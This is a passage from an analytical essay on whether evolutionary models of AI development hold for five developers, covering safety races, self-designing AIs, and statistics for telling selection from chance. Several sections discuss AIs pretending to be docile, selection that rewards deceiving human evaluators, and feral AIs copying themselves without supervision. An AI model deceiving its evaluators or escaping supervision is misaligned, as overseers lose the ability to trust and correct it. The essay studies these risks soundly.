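The possibility of failure also weakens reciprocity. A developer with a one-in-three chance of failing before the next round has a δ of at most 0.67, barely above the 0.64 threshold for five firms. If it also discounts future profit by 10%, δ falls to 0.60 and cheating becomes more profitable than cooperating. The same is true if leaders believe that the first company to build a certain system will win for good, because the winner's rivals could not retaliate.

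### Who benefits from cooperation?

Friedman and colleagues note that customers do not count as players in these markets, so cooperation means doing what is best for the firms as a group. In the five-firm example, the difference between what the product is worth to customers and what they pay is Q²/2 in total. This gain is 450 when the firms maximise their joint profit, 1,250 at the Nash output and 1,800 at the Walrasian output. Adding the firms' profits gives totals of 1,350, 1,750 and 1,800, so society does best when competition eliminates all the firms' profit.

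The ranking reverses if production harms people outside the market. With a harm of 30 per unit, the totals become 450, 250 and 0, and the cartel's output of 30 units is the best possible. For AI developers, the harm could come from models released before anyone has tested them properly. The same trust and monitoring that let five developers hold back dangerous models would also help them keep prices high or hide accidents from the public.

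## Do existing evolutionary models of AI fit a field of five developers?

Anyone modeling a market has to specify the number of firms, but writers who apply evolutionary theory to AI often leave the number of competitors open or pick a convenient one. Their conclusions may therefore not hold for five developers.

### From natural selection to selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will make advanced AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich, who dispute this, trace the argument to the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in fitness, and inheritance. Hendrycks holds that AI systems meet all three, because several systems exist, they differ in fitness, and some of their features are kept and copied. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances,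 such as among relatives or where others return favours. Hendrycks thinks those circumstances are unlikely to hold for AIs that surpass people in every respect.

A field of five developers meets Lewontin's conditions, as would a field of two, but this shows only that selection occurs and not that it outweighs chance. If the selfish type had a 10% fitness advantage, all five developers would be of that type only 59% of the time in the long run. Hendrycks's conclusion would be fairly safe for five developers only if selfishness gave a much larger advantage, such as doubling a lineage's fitness.

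The argument also relies on speed, since AI generations can follow one another much faster than biological ones, but speed cannot make up for small numbers. The odds in favour of the fitter type are r^(N−1), which do not depend on time. Faster turnover would bring five developers to the 59% sooner, and after that the field would switch between types more often.

Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks is mostly about who does the selecting. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that dog breeding does too, and it has made many dogs meek and obedient. They argue that Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. They call something domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, AI systems are still domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing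 in the wild. They add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality just as some breeders have bred dogs to fight.

Boudry and Friederich also use a scale from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats processes as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One of these is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. Boudry and Friederich mention it only in passing, but it matters a good deal for five developers. If a lineage thrives because its founder happened to know the right investor, we can infer little about its models from its success, and with only five lineages such accidents do not average out.

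The domestication reply is also weaker when there are few developers. If breeders' preference for docile models gave docile lineages only a slight edge, a less docile lineage with a 10% disadvantage, starting from a single copy, would still take over a field of five 16% of the time. Domestication protects a field that small only if breeders select strongly, for instance by refusing to release any model that fails a test.

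An AI that understands how people select could also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good objection to the evolutionary argument, but it does little to rule out deception, which could also arise from training or by accident. Boudry and Friederich partly acknowledge this when they leave other catastrophic scenarios open.

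### What would raise the number of competitors?

Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's worry about AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. With ten thousand such systems, the 1/N threshold would fall to 0.01%.

However, identical copies of one escaped model would not count as separate competitors until they began to differ. They would also all start with the behavior of a single lineage, which is an extreme founder effect. Boudry and Friederich also point out that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution by explicit criteria, in which case it would not be blind even without people in control.

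Less dramatically, selection could also act through customers if thousands of companies each gave a developer's model their own instructions, then copied whichever instructions made other companies the most money. N would be in the thousands for traits that instructions can change, such as how hard an agent bargains, but would remain at about five for traits that the developer fixes in training, such as whether the model helps to write malware. Selection could therefore produce agents that bargain ruthlessly long before it had any reliable effect on the models' deeper values. Those values would change only if developers trained their next models on what the successful agents did.

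A third possibility is that many AI systems design their own successors at the same time. Of the three, only this one has a detailed mathematical theory.

### A tree of self-designed programs

Biological mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible, but an AI that designs its successor may change almost everything in one generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) therefore replaces the usual model of a population moving across a fitness landscape with an infinite tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and each branch leads to a successor that the program might design. Once evolution has moved past a program, that program never reappears.

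The programs determine the probabilities of the branches, while people decide how much computing power to give each program's successors. That allocation is the program's fitness. The amount of a program in the next generation is

(amount of its parent) × (fitness of its parent) × (probability that the parent designs it).

A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose program X has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program Y has a fitness of 1.5, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, one unit of X has grown to 3 × 1⁹ = 3 units, and one unit of Y to 1.5 × 2⁹ = 768. Harris uses the term *lineage exponent* for the growth factor per generation that a line of descent approaches. It is 1 for X and 2 for Y. Formally, if Z(t) is the total amount descended from one unit of a program after t generations, the exponent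 is the limit of Z(t)^(1/t), where that limit exists.

A descendant cannot have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. Lines with a lower exponent than the original program shrink to a negligible share, even if they do well for a while.

In this model, fitness can fall to zero if each program can only design a slightly worse successor. Harris rules this out with a condition called *η-locking*, under which every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. Locked copies produce only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest value that any reachable program attains or comes close to.

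To see why, take a level a just below that highest value. Eventually the tree reaches a program above a, whose locked copies multiply by more than a in every generation. Programs at or below a grow more slowly, and unlocked programs above a keep losing part of their offspring to the locked lines. The locked copies above a therefore come to make up almost the entire population.

### When deception pays

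Harris applies this result to programs whose fitness is the sum of their real usefulness and their success at deceiving the people who evaluate them. If some programs come close to the maximum of both at once, evolution pushes both to the maximum, because the sum is highest only when both parts are.

Rewarding deception is not always enough to make it spread. Suppose the program with the highest combined score for usefulness and deception wins. An honest program scores 10 for usefulness and 0 for deception, while its only rival scores 8 and 3. The deceptive program wins by 11 to 10, and people end up with a less useful program. If deception took more effort, so that the rival scored only 6 for usefulness and still 3 for deception, the honest program would win by 10 to 9.

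Harris suggests that developers could reduce the pressure to deceive by allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement. A program could still exploit flaws in the tests, but it would gain nothing by fooling a human judge.

### What five runs leave out

Harris's equations track expected shares, so they contain no drift. A design that a program proposes with probability 1% makes up 1% of the next generation. If it is twice as fit as the others and its descendants keep that advantage, they make up more than half the population after seven more generations.

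The design may never appear in a limited number of runs. The chance that it is missing from five independent runs is 0.99⁵, or 95%.

| Runs | Chance that a 1% design is missing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

On Harris's tree, such a loss can be permanent, because the programs that did appear propose their own successors and none of them leads back to the missing branch. In reality, another developer may have the same idea later. Still, a theorem about the best reachable program is a poor guide to which programs five developers will reach.

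Locking could even backfire in a field of five. Suppose new programs take all five places in each round, fitness does not differ, and each unlocked program's successor has a 10% chance of being a locked copy. The expected number of unlocked programs falls by 10% per round, from 5 to about 0.05 after 44 rounds, so the chance that any remain by then is at most 5%. Once all five are locked, no new design can appear, and the field keeps whatever quality it happened to have. This cannot happen in Harris's infinite population, because a small share always keeps exploring.

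The theory fits much better inside a single developer that runs tens of thousands of agents. If 30,000 agents each designed a successor, we would expect about 300 to find the 1% design. The result about deception is then a warning about the criteria the developer uses to decide which agents continue. Whether the winning traits spread to other developers is again a question about five competitors. Harris's model doesn't address it, because the model includes no merging of code, communication between AIs or anything like distillation between rivals' models.

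### A race between safe and unsafe developers

Mathematical models of AI races have included finite numbers of developers from early on. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race over W rounds. A developer can follow safety precautions, which lowers its payoff in every round, or ignore them and advance s times as fast. The developers share a small benefit in each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize B. A developer that ignores the precautions has a probability p of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned. Inspectors may also catch it in any round, and then it earns nothing in that round.

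The model has three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and a conditional one, which is tit-for-tat with safe development in place of cooperation. Developers race in pairs and learn by pairwise comparison, using the imitation formula with β in place of w. Researchers often call this formula the Fermi rule, after a similar one in physics. The population has 100 members, and β is 0.1 in most of the calculations.

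In one of their main examples, the race has 100 rounds, the prize is 10,000, unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, inspectors catch them half the time, and the risk of a setback is 60%. Average earnings per round are then as follows:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 51 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe developer earns | 60.5 | 30.6 |

Two safe developers split the prize, so each gets 50 per round plus 1 from current business. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time a safe one would take. That is worth 150 per round, but the 60% risk reduces it to about 60. Being unsafe gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both were safe.

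### Three risk zones

When the prize is much larger than the other payoffs, two unsafe developers earn s times as much per round as two safe ones, but lose it with probability p. Mutual safety is therefore better for them if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% for s = 1.5.

Which behaviour spreads is a different matter. In a large population, safety takes over more easily than its opposite if its two payoffs add up to more than those of unsafe behaviour. In units of the prize per round, the comparison is

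1/2 + 0 > (1 − p) × (s + s/2),

which holds if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%.

Han and colleagues divide races into three zones by level of risk. In the innovation zone, where the risk is below 33%, unsafe development spreads and earns developers more than safe development. In the compliance zone, where the risk is above 78%, safe development spreads and earns more. The dilemma zone lies between these thresholds. Developers there would be better off if all were safe, but imitation leads them to develop unsafely. They conclude that regulation helps only in the dilemma zone. However, they judge outcomes by the developers' average payoff, so a low-risk race could count as a success even if it harmed the public.

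The upper boundary depends on an assumption that favours recklessness. A safe developer racing an unsafe one never receives the prize, even if its rival suffers a setback. If it did receive the prize in that case, its payoff against an unsafe rival would be p instead of 0, and safety would spread at risks above about 54%. This alternative seems at least as plausible for a race between real companies, because a company ruined by an accident can hardly keep its rivals from finishing.

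The boundary also shifts with the number of developers. For a population of N, comparing the two takeover probabilities exactly gives

p > 1 − (N − 2) / ((3N − 2) × s).

This figure is 78% for a hundred developers, 85% for five and 100% for two, so safety never has the advantage when there are only two developers. An unsafe developer takes the prize away from a rival, and this improves its relative position more when it has few rivals.

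### Teams in a race and developers in a population

Population size determines how much drift there is and whom developers can learn from. It is easily confused with the number of teams in each race, which is how many developers compete for one prize. In the main model, developers race in pairs within a population of 100.

Han and colleagues also consider races with more teams, still with a population of 100. With m teams, safety spreads only if the risk is above

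1 − 1 / (m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) × s).

For five teams, this raises the boundary from 78% to 94%. With more teams, it is more likely that at least one ignores safety and wins. These five teams come from a pool of a hundred, so there is still little drift, and the result doesn't describe a field of only five developers.

If the whole field consists of five developers in one race, both numbers are five. There is no pool in which some safe developers race only each other and share the prize, so a single unsafe developer leaves all the safe ones with no chance of winning. With the same costs and inspections as in the example, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones at every possible mix of the two, as long as the risk is below about 96%. In this model, a single race between all five is therefore worse for safety than either pairwise races or races between five teams drawn from a pool.

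### Does N matter more than β?

Suppose the same example has five developers instead of a hundred, and only one of them is unsafe. That developer earns 60.5 on average and each safe one earns 38.7, a gap of 21.8. The gap grows to 26.6 with two unsafe developers, 31.4 with three and 36.3 with four.

Under the imitation rule, the chance that the number of unsafe developers falls, divided by the chance that it rises, is e^(−β × gap). At β = 0.1 the four ratios are 0.113, 0.070, 0.043 and 0.027. The sum from the tit-for-tat game then gives

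1 + 0.113 + 0.113 × 0.070 + … ≈ 1.12,

and the lone unsafe developer takes over with probability 1/1.12, or 89%. The table gives the corresponding results for other values of β. Its last two columns show how often the whole field would be unsafe in the long run if new variants were rare and equally likely in both directions. All these figures leave out the conditional strategy.

| β | Takeover, N = 5 | Takeover, N = 100 | Unsafe in the long run, N = 5 | Unsafe in the long run, N = 100 |
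|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 21% | 2% | 53% | 87% |
| 0.01 | 31% | 11% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.1, the number of developers hardly affects the conclusion. Reducing β tenfold has a much larger effect, lowering the chance of takeover in a field of five from 89% to 31%. But when selection is that weak, the number of developers greatly affects the long-run outcome, because a hundred developers would almost always be unsafe, while five would be unsafe only three quarters of the time.

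Selection is strong here even though β is only 0.1, because its strength depends on β multiplied by the gap in earnings, and the large prize creates gaps of more than 20. When a safe developer compares itself with an unsafe one that earns 21.8 more, it switches 90% of the time. If the prize were 1,000 instead of 10,000, with β and everything else unchanged, the lone unsafe developer would take over in only 28% of cases. Claims about β are therefore hard to interpret without the units in which the model measures payoffs.

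For the same reason, a given β can be strong in a short race and weak in a long one. Han and colleagues find that safe strategies prevail in very long races because the prize adds almost nothing to earnings per round. With a million rounds and all other values unchanged, the gaps are only about 1. A hundred developers would still be safe more than 99.9% of the time, but five would be safe only 60% of the time. So the encouraging result for long races depends much more on a large population than the discouraging result for short races does.

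### An experiment with two companies

Nobody knows the right β for AI developers, but one experiment has tested how people behave in a similar game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed 338 online participants, who each played a company in a race against one other participant.

A safe choice moved the company forward by one step, and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Against a safe rival, an unsafe choice also earned 2.4 in that round and a safe choice earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, they earned 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, but could then lose all its earnings in a setback. The risk of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option,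 up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Both of the researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Participants were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and about 56% of choices from the second round on were unsafe in both groups. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the share of unsafe choices was 64%.

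They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants tended to follow their rival. In a regression without interaction effects, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move. In the type of regression registered in advance, the effect was smaller and not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both participants had just chosen safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was significant only if the analysis accounted for the first-round choice (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 otherwise). For participants who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not establish cause and effect. The experiment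 gives only tentative support to the plausible idea that companies take risks when they fall behind.

The tendency to follow a rival could have larger effects among five companies than between two. In the multi-team version of Han and colleagues' model, a conditional developer stays safe only if every team was safe in the previous round. If each rival is unsafe in 10% of rounds, independently of the others, a developer with one rival sees a fully safe round 90% of the time. With four rivals, this drops to 66%. An experiment with pairs cannot show whether people in larger groups would react to a single unsafe rival or only to a majority.

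### Weak selection and high mutation

Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to their results, adding a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. They set the mutation rate at 5%, so strategies often changed at random, and the best fit then came from very weak selection (β = 0.01). In their comparison case, β was 2.

The strength of selection, β, makes a large difference in a field of five. With their payoffs and a maximum risk of 60%, a developer that is always unsafe would take over from four that are always safe in 24% of cases at β = 0.01, barely more than the 20% expected without selection. At β = 2, it would almost always take over.

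With these payoffs, the stability of safe behavior also depends on N. Two safe companies earn 59 each over the race, while an unsafe company facing a safe one earns 48.6 and leaves it with 5.4. In a large population, a lone unsafe company therefore earns less than the others, and selection does not favor it. Among five companies, each safe company meets the unsafe one in a quarter of its races, which lowers its average to 45.6, less than the unsafe company earns. Always being safe resists a lone unsafe rival only if there are at least seven companies.

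The fitted value, β = 0.01, is a rough measure of how noisy the participants' choices were. It does not show how strongly selection acts in AI races or how readily companies imitate success. The researchers compared the model with only three numbers, the median share of unsafe choices in each group. Weak selection and frequent mutation also push the model towards a mix of all four strategies, which can resemble many kinds of noisy behaviour. Most importantly, each participant played only one race, so they could not copy the strategies of people who had done well in earlier ones.

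### A race that is run only once

The long-run percentages in these models are the share of time a population would spend in each state if it kept racing and imitating indefinitely. A race for AI supremacy may happen only once, in which case the outcome depends on where the race starts.

Suppose all five developers are safe today and, on average, one of them tries the unsafe strategy every ten years. If the field becomes unsafe, one of them tries the safe strategy just as often. At β = 0.01, the field would be safe only 24% of the time in the long run, but the probability of it being safe would be 74% after ten years and 33% after fifty. Even at β = 0.1, where the long-run share is practically zero, the probability after ten years would be 39%. The long-run share is therefore the wrong forecast for a race that ends within ten years.

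Imitation has another problem in a short race, because almost all the advantage of being unsafe comes from the prize, which nobody receives until the race is over. In the example with a 60% risk, a safe developer racing an unsafe one earns 1.8 per round from current business, while the unsafe one earns 1.2 because inspectors keep catching it. Developers that copied whoever was earning more during the race would copy the safe one. They would copy the unsafe one only if they, or their investors, already acted on who they expected to win. The imitation rule then describes beliefs about the future more than past success, and five companies may share the same mistaken belief.

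The long-run figures are more useful if developers run many smaller races, for example to build the best coding assistant or the best system for drug discovery. This fits the model of Han and colleagues, who define their race for a particular domain. Developers could then see who won earlier races and copy the winners' approach to safety in later ones. In a final race, they would have no later race in which to apply what they learned, so a forecast would have to start from the five developers' actual practices and consider which of those practices are likely to change before the race ends.

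## Can selection be told apart from chance with five cases?

Models of AI races assume some strength of selection, but nobody has measured it for real developers. One could estimate it by checking whether the fastest-growing developers share a trait. But if A and B, whose models ask for permission, outgrow the other three, that wouldn't show that the market rewards asking, because chance often produces such patterns among five developers, and a trait can also spread because of something else in its lineage.

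### The Price equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that divides any change in a population's average trait into two parts. Give each developer a share q of total revenue, a growth factor w (its revenue now divided by its revenue before) and a trait score z. Then

change in the average of z = Cov(w/w̄, z) + Σ q′ × Δz.

Here w̄ is the average growth factor, q′ is a developer's share after growth, and Δz is the change in its own score. The first term is the covariance between the trait and relative growth, which is positive if developers with high scores tend to outgrow the average. The second term adds up the changes within lineages.

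Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives this in a few lines. The new average is Σ q′ × (z + Δz) and the old one is Σ q × z, so the difference is

Σ (q′ − q) × z + Σ q′ × Δz.

Since each developer's new share is its old share times its relative growth, the first sum is the covariance.

Suppose five developers start with equal revenue, and scores from 1 to 5 measure how readily their models ask for permission. Over two years, one developer quadruples its revenue, two double theirs and two stand still. The average growth factor is 2, and the shares become 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10%. If the developers with the highest scores grew most, the new average is

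0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7,

compared with 3 at the start. If the head of the largest developer then lowers its score from 5 to 3, the second term is 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8, and the average drops to 2.9. One founder decision has more than cancelled two years of uneven growth. Harris derives the same equation before turning to AI systems that design their successors, and expects those successors to differ greatly from their parents. In that case the second term could easily outweigh the first.

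Frank reports that van Veelen and colleagues compare the Price equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that you always have to score one goal more than your opponent, which is true but no help. Frank agrees that the equation is a mathematical identity, but thinks that separating selection from everything else still gives insight. For five developers the critics have a point, because the covariance shows that high-scoring developers grew more, but not why. Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, notes that the equation is exact only once everyone's growth is known. Bourrat (2015), in *Reconceptualising Evolution by Natural Selection*, prefers to call w reproductive output instead of fitness, because it can reflect accidents as well as selection. If a fire ruins developer D, for example, the covariance changes even though D's values had nothing to do with the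 fire.

Applications outside biology can blur this distinction. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, a study of online communities, describes the covariance term as selective forces and everything else as stochastic forces. For five AI developers, those labels would be almost backwards, because luck in growth enters the covariance term and leaders' deliberate decisions enter the second term.

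### Thirty possible pairings

We can see how much the average can shift by chance by assigning the growth factors 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 to the five scores at random. There are 120 ways to do this, but only 30 give different pairings, because swapping two developers with the same growth factor changes nothing.

| Shift in the average score, up or down | Pairings out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.5 or 0.6 | 8 |
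| 0.3 or 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.1 or 0.2 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 |

Two thirds of the pairings shift the average by at least 0.3, although the trait has no effect on growth in any of them. Even the most extreme result, a shift of 0.7 in either direction, is weak evidence. It has a probability of 2/30, or 1 in 15, so no result in this example can meet researchers' usual standard of a probability below 5%.

If all five growth factors differed, there would be 120 distinct pairings, and a result could reach the 5% level only if growth followed the trait almost perfectly. With a yes-or-no trait, no result from five developers can reach that level. If A and B are the only developers whose models ask for permission, they will be the two fastest-growing of the five one time in ten by chance alone. A two-sided test would need eight developers, four with the trait and four without, to reach the 5% level, and all four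 in one group would have to outgrow all four in the other.

Models also differ in many ways, so anyone who looks for patterns will find some. With 20 unrelated traits, there is a 75% chance that at least one shows the most extreme pairing. A weak result isn't evidence against selection either, because five developers are too few to reveal even a fairly strong effect.

Averaging out the luck would not completely solve the problem. Rice shows that the covariance can favour a type whose results vary less, even if its expected growth is no higher. Suppose five developers start with equal revenue. Four always double it, while the fifth either quadruples it or loses everything, with equal probability. All five have an expected growth factor of 2, but the fifth's share of revenue goes from 20% to either 33% or zero, which averages 17%. A habit shared by the four steady developers would therefore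 gain share on average. Rice does not count this as selection, because the habit does not raise expected growth. The effect fades in large populations if the members' luck is independent.

### Hitchhiking, genetic draft and clonal interference

Even a pattern too strong to be chance would not show that the trait caused the growth. The trait could be hitchhiking, which means spreading because it is passed on with something else that causes growth. Even a mildly harmful gene can hitchhike in bacteria, because they pass on all their genes together. In sexual species, *recombination* mixes the genes of two parents, so a gene can become separated from its neighbours and spread or disappear because of its own effects.

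An AI developer's values likewise come bundled with its capability, capital and distribution (the products and contracts through which it reaches customers). Suppose A's capability alone would make its revenue grow at 1.5 times its rivals' rate, but asking for permission annoys users and reduces that rate by 10%. A's relative fitness is then 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and after five years its revenue has grown 4.5 times as much as its rivals'. The covariance between asking and growth is strongly positive, even though asking slowed A's growth.

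The geneticist John Gillespie pointed out that hitchhiking also creates randomness, because which traits benefit depends on where the next useful mutation happens to appear. He called this *genetic draft*. Suppose two of five developers have a habit of asking for permission, and one of the five, chosen by chance, makes a breakthrough and wins the whole market. The habit then takes over 40% of the time and disappears 60% of the time. The odds are the same if 400 of 1,000 developers have the habit and one of the thousand, again chosen by chance, wins everything. Drift weakens as the number of competitors grows, but draft does not necessarily weaken, so adding developers would not make values more predictable if each breakthrough still led one lineage to take over with all its traits.

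*Clonal interference* occurs when useful mutations appear in separate lineages that cannot combine them. Suppose developer A finds a training method worth a 30% advantage and developer B finds a safety filter worth 20%. Each would have good prospects against rivals with neither, but A's advantage over B is 1.3/1.2, or about 8%, well below the 20% threshold for five competitors. The winner may be a matter of luck, and if A wins, B's useful filter disappears. A developer with both would have had a 56% advantage over those rivals.

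Copying single practices has the same effect as recombination. If rivals adopt A's training method within months, A loses its lead before its other habits have spread, and B can use the method alongside its own filter. The expected amount of hitchhiking therefore depends on how quickly capability spreads between developers compared with how quickly customers switch developers.

### Revenue growth as a measure of fitness

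Revenue is an obvious measure of a developer's fitness because it helps pay for the next models. Anthropic says its annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. Reuters put it above $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). The Business Times reported that OpenAI's rose from over $20 billion at the end of 2025 to over $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, August 2026).

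On these figures, Anthropic's revenue grew about sevenfold while OpenAI's doubled, and Anthropic's share of their combined revenue rose from 31% to 62%. Differences in growth between developers can therefore be far larger than the 20% threshold. But every trait that Anthropic has and OpenAI lacks gained the same 31 percentage points, whether that trait is a value held by its models or a name that begins with A. Selection between the two companies may have been strong, but these figures can't be used to measure selection on any particular value.

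Which company is growing faster can also depend on the dates compared. Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion. If that figure is comparable with the one from August, OpenAI's revenue grew by as much as 75% in under seven weeks and may have grown faster than Anthropic's. A forecaster who inferred from growth which values the market prefers might then have had to reverse the conclusion within two months. A jump this large could also mean that the two reports counted different things.

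Revenue is an incomplete measure of fitness. Investors can fund a developer for years while its sales are small, and a practice can spread to all five developers by imitation without any change in their revenue.

### Testing for drift in language

Linguists have a similar problem but much more data. When one form of a word replaces another, speakers may prefer the new form or just repeat whichever form they happened to hear. *Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016) tested whether drift alone could explain such changes in English. A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2017, with Newberry as first author.

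Their test measures how a form's share of use changes from one period to the next. Drift moves a share x fastest when both forms are equally common, so the test divides each change by the square root of x(1 − x)t, where t is the time elapsed. With drift alone, the rescaled changes scatter around zero, while selection pushes them in one direction. Population size affects only how widely they scatter, so the researchers did not need to know it.

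The test was applied to 36 verbs with two past-tense forms, using about 704,000 examples from American texts written between 1810 and 2009. It ruled out drift at the 5% level for only six verbs, compared with about two expected by chance. Linguists had expected irregular forms to give way to regular ones, but four of the six verbs moved the other way, as when *snuck* gained on *sneaked*. Drift remained a possible explanation for *spilt* and *spilled*, and for *burnt* and *burned*.

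They also found that drift and selection may act one after the other. English speakers once said "Asked you a question?" and later "Did you ask a question?". The team could not rule out that *do* spread in questions by drift, but found selection for it in negative statements and commands. They suggest that *do* became common in questions by chance, and that this led speakers to favour it elsewhere. A habit among AI developers could similarly spread by luck at first, then by selection once customers came to expect it.

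Even with this much data, the results depend on the method. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) reports p-values below 5% for at least 18 verbs, including *burn* (0.004) and *spill* (practically zero). These are the same two verbs for which Ahern and colleagues could not rule out drift.

Five developers provide almost no data for tests of this kind. Suppose the permission habit spreads from one developer to all five without a setback, which takes four rises in a row. If the habit is neutral, each change is as likely to be a fall as a rise, so the probability of four straight rises is (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. Even an uninterrupted takeover of the industry would therefore not rule out drift at the 5% level. It would be only 1.2 times as likely as under drift if the habit gave a 10% advantage, and about three times as likely if the habit doubled fitness.

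An 80% chance of detecting a 10% advantage would require observing about 3,500 such rises and falls. At two a year, that would take more than 1,700 years. Detecting a doubling of fitness would require about 70 rises and falls, which would take about 35 years, and the market would have to keep rewarding the same habits throughout.

### How long must a company succeed to rule out luck?

*How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) tested whether a company's success could be luck by comparing American companies' records from 1965 to 2008 with a model in which companies move up and down the rankings by chance. More companies stayed at the top than the model predicted, but the model still produced enough apparent successes by chance to fool many observers.

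Ivey Business Journal's *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio* explains an earlier version of the method. The researchers ranked companies each year by return on assets, adjusted for industry, size and other factors, and divided them into tenths. A company in the top tenth had a 49% chance of being there again the next year. They then simulated the history of over 17,000 companies a thousand times, randomly assigning each company to a tenth every year according to such probabilities.

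For a single company with ten years of data, four years in the top tenth are enough to be 90% confident that its record reflects more than chance as the model defines it. But among thousands of companies, many will reach four years by chance. To keep the risk of a false positive below 10%, the researchers had to require all ten years. Eleven studies of business success had cited 228 companies as examples. The researchers could assess 150 of them, and only 30 met the strict standard.

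A company with a real and lasting advantage also tends to stay at the top, and the loaded-die model treats part of that persistence as chance. A company that fails the test may therefore still have had such an advantage, even though its record does not stand out. The number of companies that succeed repeatedly can also be only a little higher than chance would produce. *Lucky or Good?* (2010), a blog post about a conference version of the study, reports that 45 companies reached the top tenth at least five times, while about 37 would have done so by chance.

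AI developers have much shorter records. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so even ten good years in a row are not yet possible. False positives are still a problem with five companies instead of 17,000, because these five attract attention for having succeeded when many other start-ups did not. They are more like the companies in a book on business success than like five companies chosen in advance.

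Success can also lead to more success, since revenue buys computing power, which helps to build better models. *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance* (2012) shows that a longer run of success can then be weaker evidence of ability than a shorter one. For example, suppose half of all companies are good, and that a good one succeeds in 70% of years and an ordinary one in 30%. After three successes in a row, a company is good with probability 93%. Now suppose that only the first year's result depends on ability, and that any company that succeeds that year has a 95% chance of succeeding in each later year. After six successes in a row, the probability is only 70%, because good and ordinary companies were equally likely to succeed in the last five years.

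### How strongly do markets select?

If markets reward better companies, they should reward productive ones. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, tested this using data from 2000 to 2007 on about 36,000 manufacturing companies in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

They first divided the growth in each industry's productivity into two parts, much as the Price equation does. One part came from changes within companies and the other from workers moving between companies that differ in productivity. The second part, which economists often take as a measure of selection, had a median of 10% of the total in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in the United Kingdom and −1% in Germany. Most of the growth therefore came from changes within companies.

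Dosi and colleagues then looked at how well productivity predicts the growth of a company's sales. In the typical industry, it accounted for 14 to 19% of the variation, depending on the country. Nearly all of this came from changes in productivity, and its level had almost no predictive power. They think the likely errors in their method would exaggerate the link, so the true figures may be lower.

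These figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.4 between productivity and growth. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size requires about 47 companies. With five companies, the observed correlation must be at least 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A model's values probably affect growth less than productivity does. If a value explained 1% of the variation in growth, detecting its effect would require about 780 companies.

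AI may not behave like manufacturing, because customers can switch between models more easily than between suppliers of machine parts. But *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) followed American companies founded in 2004 through their first eight years and again found modest effects. Productive companies grew faster and survived longer, while profitability had almost no effect. Selection was stronger in services, in low-tech industries and in less concentrated ones. AI is a high-tech industry with few leading firms, so only the finding about services gives a reason to expect stronger selection there.

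### What would give better evidence?

More years of growth figures would help little, because the same few combinations of traits would keep growing or shrinking together. Bourrat treats natural selection as a causal process, which suggests that a better test would be to change one trait, keep everything else the same, and see whether growth changes.

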